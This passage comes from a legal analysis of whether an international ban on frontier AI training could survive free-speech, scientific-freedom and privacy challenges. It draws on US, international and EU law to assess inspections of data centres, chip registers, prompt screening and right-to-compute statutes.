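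A government can avoid much of this by refusing to pay for the research. American agencies can generally choose which projects to fund, as they did when they paused funding for gain-of-function research. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that agencies may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded project.

Lawyers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model weights, because people cannot read weights as they read source code. Mark and Scher think it probably does not, because nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one and the numbers serve to instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, and say the *Bernstein* court refused to protect object code. In fact, the judges expressed no opinion on it, because Bernstein had not tried to publish any.

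An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, also rejects a general right to distribute weights. It responds to a comment in which digital-rights groups and academics warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Their point is reasonable for researchers who study how models work, since they often need to share the weights themselves to explain a finding. A company that releases a model for customers to run has a weaker claim. A court could protect sharing for research and still allow a general limit on release, perhaps with an exemption for vetted researchers.

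Even if weights are not speech, a model's answers might be. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The case, brought by a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, settled before any court resolved the question. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many outputs deserve protection, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises the judge's reasoning as contrary to law and logic. The law professor Peter Salib argues that outputs are not protected speech, because no person is using them to say anything in particular.

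Mark and Scher fall between these positions. They expect courts to protect a model's answer as the speech of the person who used the model to write it, but not to give the model its own rights. Readers also have a claim, since in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post. This approach seems most likely to prevail because it fits how courts already treat people who speak with the help of machines.

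Protecting models' outputs as speech would not by itself defeat a ceiling on training, because the ceiling applies whatever a model writes. It would be a greater obstacle to a law that banned models because of their answers. Another article in Lawfare argues that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban systems able to deceive humans, and regulators would often have to judge that ability from what a model wrote. A ban on models that gave workable instructions for a biological weapon would have the best chance of surviving strict scrutiny, because the government's reason is compelling and the rule could be narrow.

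Milder rules can also face lawsuits. When California required AI companies to publish information about their training data, Elon Musk's xAI sued, claiming that the state was forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law but cautioned that xAI might still win, according to LawAI. A rule that made researchers publicly disclose their plans could face the same challenge.

University teaching has strong protection. In 1967 the Supreme Court called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment when it struck down New York's rules for excluding "subversive" teachers. If a professor explained published optimisers to a class, the government would struggle to show that silencing her was necessary, because the knowledge would already be public. The American Association of University Professors argued in Junger's case that code has its clearest claim to protection when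 scholars use it to communicate with each other.

A ban might also affect who could attend the class. Junger worried that the encryption rules would stop him from admitting foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. American universities, which draw a large share of their AI students from abroad, would face the same problem if a future law treated explaining a restricted method to a foreigner as exporting it. The government could more easily defend a rule, similar to the one in *Holder*, that forbade training the staff of a listed project but left ordinary courses alone.

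### International standards

Outside the United States, the main treaties let governments restrict speech and science more readily, but they still require proof that a restriction is necessary or proportionate.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and share "information and ideas of all kinds", regardless of borders. A government can limit this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, says a government must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat. This test resembles the American one for prior restraints, so a ban on the mathematician's paper would face a similar difficulty.

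Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The treaty allows limits set by law if they are compatible with the nature of the right and serve only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The UN committee that interprets the treaty accepts precautions against unacceptable harm before the science is certain. Supporters of a ban can therefore make a better case under this article than under Article 19, although the committee adds that precaution should not block beneficial scientific progress.

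The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not the one on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and China has done the reverse. Neither treaty gives researchers much practical help in those countries, because American courts do not enforce the civil-rights covenant directly and the UN committees cannot overturn a national law.

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is easier to enforce. It states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. But Article 52 allows limits if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a genuine public interest. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that Hungary had breached Article 13 with a law that forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching to Vienna.

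The Charter binds EU institutions, but it binds national governments only when they apply EU law. A ban adopted by the EU would therefore have to pass the test in Article 52. A ceiling on very large training runs could plausibly pass, since it leaves most research free. A broad ban on studying optimisers or training data would be much less likely to pass, especially if the EU could get most of the protection by limiting chips. Such a broad ban would also reverse current EU policy, because the AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

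## Whether inspections and chip registers are compatible with privacy law

Even if a ban survived a free-speech challenge, it could still be challenged over how officials enforced it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people and their homes, papers and belongings, and courts apply it to business premises too. Officials looking for evidence of a crime must usually show a judge probable cause, meaning a fair probability that they will find the evidence in a particular place. Inspectors checking whether a business follows regulations can often search on weaker grounds.

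### Inspecting a business

On 11 September 1975, a federal safety inspector entered the customer area of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner refused to let him go further without a warrant, which the law authorising the inspection did not expressly require. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, but it made such warrants easy to get. Inspectors can get one without suspecting a violation if they show that they chose the business by reasonable standards, such as a neutral plan for spreading visits across an industry. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise.

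Some "closely regulated" industries get less protection. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about five plainclothes police officers who inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant. The Court allowed such inspections on three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. The regulation would not work if inspectors needed warrants.
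3. The law itself protects owners as well as a warrant would, by telling them to expect inspections and limiting when, where and how far officials may search.

An industry can fall under this exception without a long history of regulation. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned a stone quarry, the Supreme Court asked how extensive and regular the regulation was, not how old it was. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in the junkyard case, warned that "few businesses will escape such a finding". New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution, but that ruling does not bind federal inspectors.

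*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. The Court said its past decisions had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. It held that hotels did not qualify because running one does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public.

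### Records that another company holds

In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court ruled that people lose their Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to dialled telephone numbers. The NSA's bulk collection of call records relied on the same reasoning.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the doctrine. Police had obtained a week of records showing which masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that obtaining them was a search, because the records revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers and nobody can take part in modern life without producing them.

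The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a bank robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. They later asked for two hours of records on some of the phones, and Google gave them three names. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of records did not count as a search and that users had chosen to switch the location service on. The Court rejected both arguments. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

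Five justices joined that opinion. Neil Gorsuch reached the same result but reasoned that the records were the suspect's property because the suspect could edit, export or delete them. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It also left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, so the government can probably still obtain ordinary billing records without a warrant.

### Four targets of a search

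The same ban could lead officials to search very different places:

| Target | What officials would probably need | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A very large commercial data centre | Consent, licence terms or an administrative warrant | Inspectors who stay permanently; trade secrets |
| A university cluster of 24 chips | The university's consent or an administrative warrant | Researchers' private files and unpublished work |
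| A home computer | A warrant, with probable cause if they seek evidence of a crime | The special protection of the home |
| A cloud customer's prompts | A warrant for a particular account, based on probable cause | Screening everyone without suspicion |

Large data centres are the easiest of these to inspect. Officials can photograph them from the air, because the Court ruled in 1986 that aerial photographs of a Dow Chemical plant were not a search. It suggested, however, that using satellite technology unavailable to the public might require a warrant. Inspectors could enter with administrative warrants issued under a neutral plan, and the random selection of chips in Shavit's protocol would suit such a plan. Sanders's moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate sets out no warrant procedure for its inspections, so officials would probably need a warrant whenever an owner refused entry.

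AI data centres are not closely regulated today. Congress could try to change that by licensing them and regulating their operation in detail. The government would then have to persuade a court that running one is inherently dangerous, as *Patel* seems to require. That argument is stronger for data centres that train frontier models than for those that store photographs.

Stationing permanent inspectors in data centres could also count as taking property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers enter their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It said ordinary safety inspections were different and the government could require access as a condition of a licence. A licence would therefore be the safest legal basis for the continuous presence that Scher and colleagues want.

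A university with 24 H100s would be over the treaty's limit, but university laboratories are hardly a closely regulated industry, so inspectors would need consent or a warrant. The university could consent to a count of its chips, but it might not be able to consent to a search of a professor's private files. A warrant to count the chips would not justify reading the professor's unpublished papers.

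Requiring the university to register the cluster should be lawful, because governments have long required businesses to report on what they own and sell. If officials demanded the underlying records, *Patel* suggests that the university must have a chance to object before handing them over. A register could be harder to enforce against an individual who already holds an illegal cluster, because reporting it would mean confessing to a crime, and individuals have a right against self-incrimination that companies and universities lack. The Court refused to enforce a similar duty to register firearms in 1968. Congress then forbade prosecutors to use the registration against the owner, and an AI law could do the same.

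Homes have much stronger protection. The Supreme Court distinguished them from businesses in *Dewey*, and officials generally need a warrant to search them. In 2001 the Court held that police needed a warrant even to point a thermal camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana under lamps. Officials therefore could not lawfully scan a street of houses for AI chips this way without warrants, even though sixteen H100s give off about as much heat as ten portable heaters.

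Electricity readings are weaker evidence of illegal chips and have less legal protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city in Illinois carried out a search when it recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable because the city was not looking for crime. Officials who used the same readings to look for illegal chips would lose that justification.

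A cloud customer's prompts are the hardest case. After *Chatrie*, a court would probably protect them, because they resemble documents more than telephone numbers. The government could argue that a user sends a prompt to the AI company itself, whereas Google only stores the emails a user sends to other people. This argument is weak, since people use chatbots much as they use a search engine or a diary. Foreign customers would have less protection, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment does not generally protect foreigners' property abroad.

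An AI company may screen its customers' prompts on its own initiative without violating the Fourth Amendment. If the law compelled it to screen them for the government, the company would probably count as the government's agent, and the screening would be a search of every customer without suspicion. The Supreme Court has allowed drug-sniffing dogs to check luggage and cars without a warrant because they reveal only whether illegal drugs are present. The government might compare a classifier to these dogs, but one that flags about 1,100 innocent conversations for each violation, as in the earlier example, reveals much more.

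*Chatrie* also shows how a warrant for screening could go wrong. Google identified 19 phones near the bank, and police asked for more information on all of them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate Supreme Court opinion, objected that police narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Records for three of those nine showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital. A warrant for AI prompts would have the same fault if it let inspectors decide for themselves which flagged conversations to open.

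Companies may also make themselves unable to comply with warrants. In July 2025 Google moved its location records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for those records. An AI company could similarly encrypt conversations so that only the user could read them, unless the ban prohibited it.

### How the chemical weapons treaty fits the Constitution

The United States has already had to reconcile foreign inspectors with the Fourth Amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an international team inspect private American chemical plants. Congress set out the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

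Before any inspection, the US government must ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It does not need to suspect wrongdoing, but it must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the treaty's procedures, which select some kinds of plant at random. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly, and an owner who wilfully blocks the authorised inspection breaks the law.

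A challenge inspection of a suspected site requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The requesting country must supply its evidence or reasons, and the warrant must list the areas, documents and computers that inspectors may examine.

Congress could copy much of this for AI. Administrative warrants would suit declared data centres, and a U.S. Code provision for "facility agreements" offers a way to settle procedures for a particular site in advance. But several of the Act's protections would work badly for a ban on AI research:

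- Many plants can receive only one routine inspection a year. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI treaty's training ceiling more than 120 times between annual visits.
- Inspections do not cover research data unless the Convention requires it. An AI inspector might need to see little else.
- Samples taken in the United States may not leave the country for analysis. A similar rule for AI would keep model weights at home, but foreign inspectors would have to trust equipment on American soil.
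- The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. Nearly every frontier data centre could qualify, and China could claim the same right.

The first problem is fairly easy to solve, because the Act sets no fixed annual number of inspections for the plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals and bases their frequency on risk. The president's veto is a more serious problem, because a treaty with such a veto would be weakest at military sites, where secret AI work is especially likely.

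The probable cause requirement could also put the United States in breach of an AI treaty. Suppose Chinese intelligence reported a hidden cluster in Texas but would not reveal its source. An American judge might reasonably refuse a warrant, and Chinese officials might see the refusal as obstruction. No judge has yet faced such a request under the 1998 Act. The treaty could reduce this risk by giving governments enough time to present secret evidence to a judge in private.

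### The European test

Article 52 of the EU Charter requires limits on privacy, like limits on scientific freedom, to be necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice has applied this test strictly to laws that make companies store data about everyone.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an EU law that required telecoms companies to keep records, for six months to two years, of who contacted whom, when and from where. The law covered people with no link to any crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that national governments could not impose such general retention even to fight serious crime. It also held that, except in urgent cases, a court or independent body must approve officials' access to stored records beforehand.

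*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed an exception for national security. A government facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" can order general data retention for a limited period. It can renew the order if the threat persists, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order.

The proposed archive of all prompts and answers would be harder to defend than a store of telephone records, because it would contain what people wrote. In its first *Schrems* judgment, in 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, which no public interest can justify. The gateway design would not give inspectors general access, but a European court would still ask why companies had to keep everyone's text.

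Supporters could argue that superintelligence threatens national security more than terrorism does. They would need current evidence of that threat, and a ban with no end date would be hard to defend under an exception meant to be temporary. The necessity test would also favour less intrusive methods, so if slow cables between groups of chips could prevent most forbidden training, a government would struggle to justify storing every conversation as well.

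A register of large clusters would very probably comply with privacy law, since it would contain little personal information. Inspections of business premises have a precedent. The European Commission can search a company suspected of fixing prices without asking a judge first, though the company can challenge the search in court afterwards. The Commission needs a national court's approval to search a manager's home.

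### State "right to compute" laws

Some American legislators want to protect computers more directly, and Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state restriction on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which it defines as one that the government cannot protect by less restrictive means. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that courts apply to censorship. The Act covers hardware, software, algorithms and cryptography.

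In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue that governments should punish harmful conduct rather than regulate computing power. They work for the Abundance Institute, which promotes right-to-compute laws. Their example of a violation of that right is a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server. The MIRI treaty would affect almost no such families, at least at first.

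Right-to-compute laws have spread slowly. Barkley and Chinault list bills in Ohio and South Carolina. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that a measure in Idaho stalled in committee, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* reports that New Hampshire's bill did not become law.

Montana's Act would do little to stop a national ban. It binds only the state and its local governments, and it expressly leaves federal law unchanged. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute would override it anyway. A ratified treaty could also override it, though Congress would usually have to pass a statute to put the treaty into effect. An informal understanding between the American and Chinese presidents would not have that legal force. The Act also protects only lawful uses, so it would offer no defence to someone who broke a federal limit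 on training.

Montana could still slow enforcement by refusing to help. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. Under that ruling, Congress could not make Montana's police look for hidden chips. Federal inspectors would have to do the work themselves, which matters most for small clusters because finding them takes many people.

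### What safeguards would cost in detection

Every legal protection gives some cover to people who are breaking the rules, but the amount varies a great deal:

| Safeguard | What it protects | How it could delay or weaken detection |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Owners and users, against searches without good reason | A true suspicion may fall short of probable cause |
| Purpose limits | People whose private information turns up in an inspection | Agencies may be unable to combine their clues |
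| Independent review | The public, against secret or stretched readings of the law | Hearings take time, and more people learn secret evidence |
| Expiry dates | The public, against powers that outlast their need | A patient cheat can wait, and deleted records can hide long projects |
| Compensation | Owners of chips and trade secrets | Inspectors may avoid costly searches if their budget is small |

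Waiting for a warrant does more harm when the cluster is large. An owner with 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run during a week's delay. The same run would take more than three years on 24 chips, so a month in court would hardly matter. American law suits this difference fairly well, because it makes large commercial sites easier to search than homes. It works less well for small experiments, since one chip can finish some of them in a day or two, though the files may remain as evidence.

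An owner who learns of a planned search could move chips or delete files before inspectors arrive. Judges can prevent this by issuing warrants without notifying the owner first. When officials have probable cause, they can also guard a building for a short time while they apply for a warrant. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that police had acted lawfully when they kept a man out of his home for about two hours while they got one.

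A purpose limit would stop inspectors from passing what they found to tax, immigration or ordinary criminal investigators. It would have to let them report violations of the ban and immediate threats to life. With those exceptions, it should do little to weaken detection and might even improve it, because a company that fears unrelated prosecutions has more reason to hide its records.

The surveillance court in the NSA's case heard only the government, so independent review would have been valuable. A similar court for AI could appoint a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the people under surveillance. Judges could review general rules, such as what a classifier is set to detect, before they took effect, and could review urgent inspections soon after they happened. Reviewing every routine check in advance would be much slower and add little protection, because a random check singles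 nobody out.

Expiry dates are harder to reconcile with a long ban. If all inspection powers ended after five years, a government could prepare a secret project and wait for that date, and its rivals might prepare their own in case the powers lapsed. Congress could reduce this danger by voting on renewal a year early and having the most intrusive powers expire soonest. Stored data needs a separate deletion deadline. Deleting prompts after 30 days would greatly reduce what a thief could steal, but inspectors could then check only the last month of a year-long training run.

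The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, but a ban on training would probably not count as taking the chips, since their owners could still use them for inference. Forcing a university to hand over its servers, or leaking a company's trade secrets, would give the owner a stronger claim. A section of the 1998 Act, listed in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter, lets owners sue the government over property that inspectors take.

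An AI law could go further and pay for every chip that owners had to give up. At $30,000 each, a cluster of 24 H100s would cost $720,000. If Scher and colleagues' upper estimate of one million smuggled H100s is right, buying them all would cost $30 billion. The offer would appeal more to honest owners than to a secret state project, but each cluster sold to the government would leave inspectors one fewer to find.
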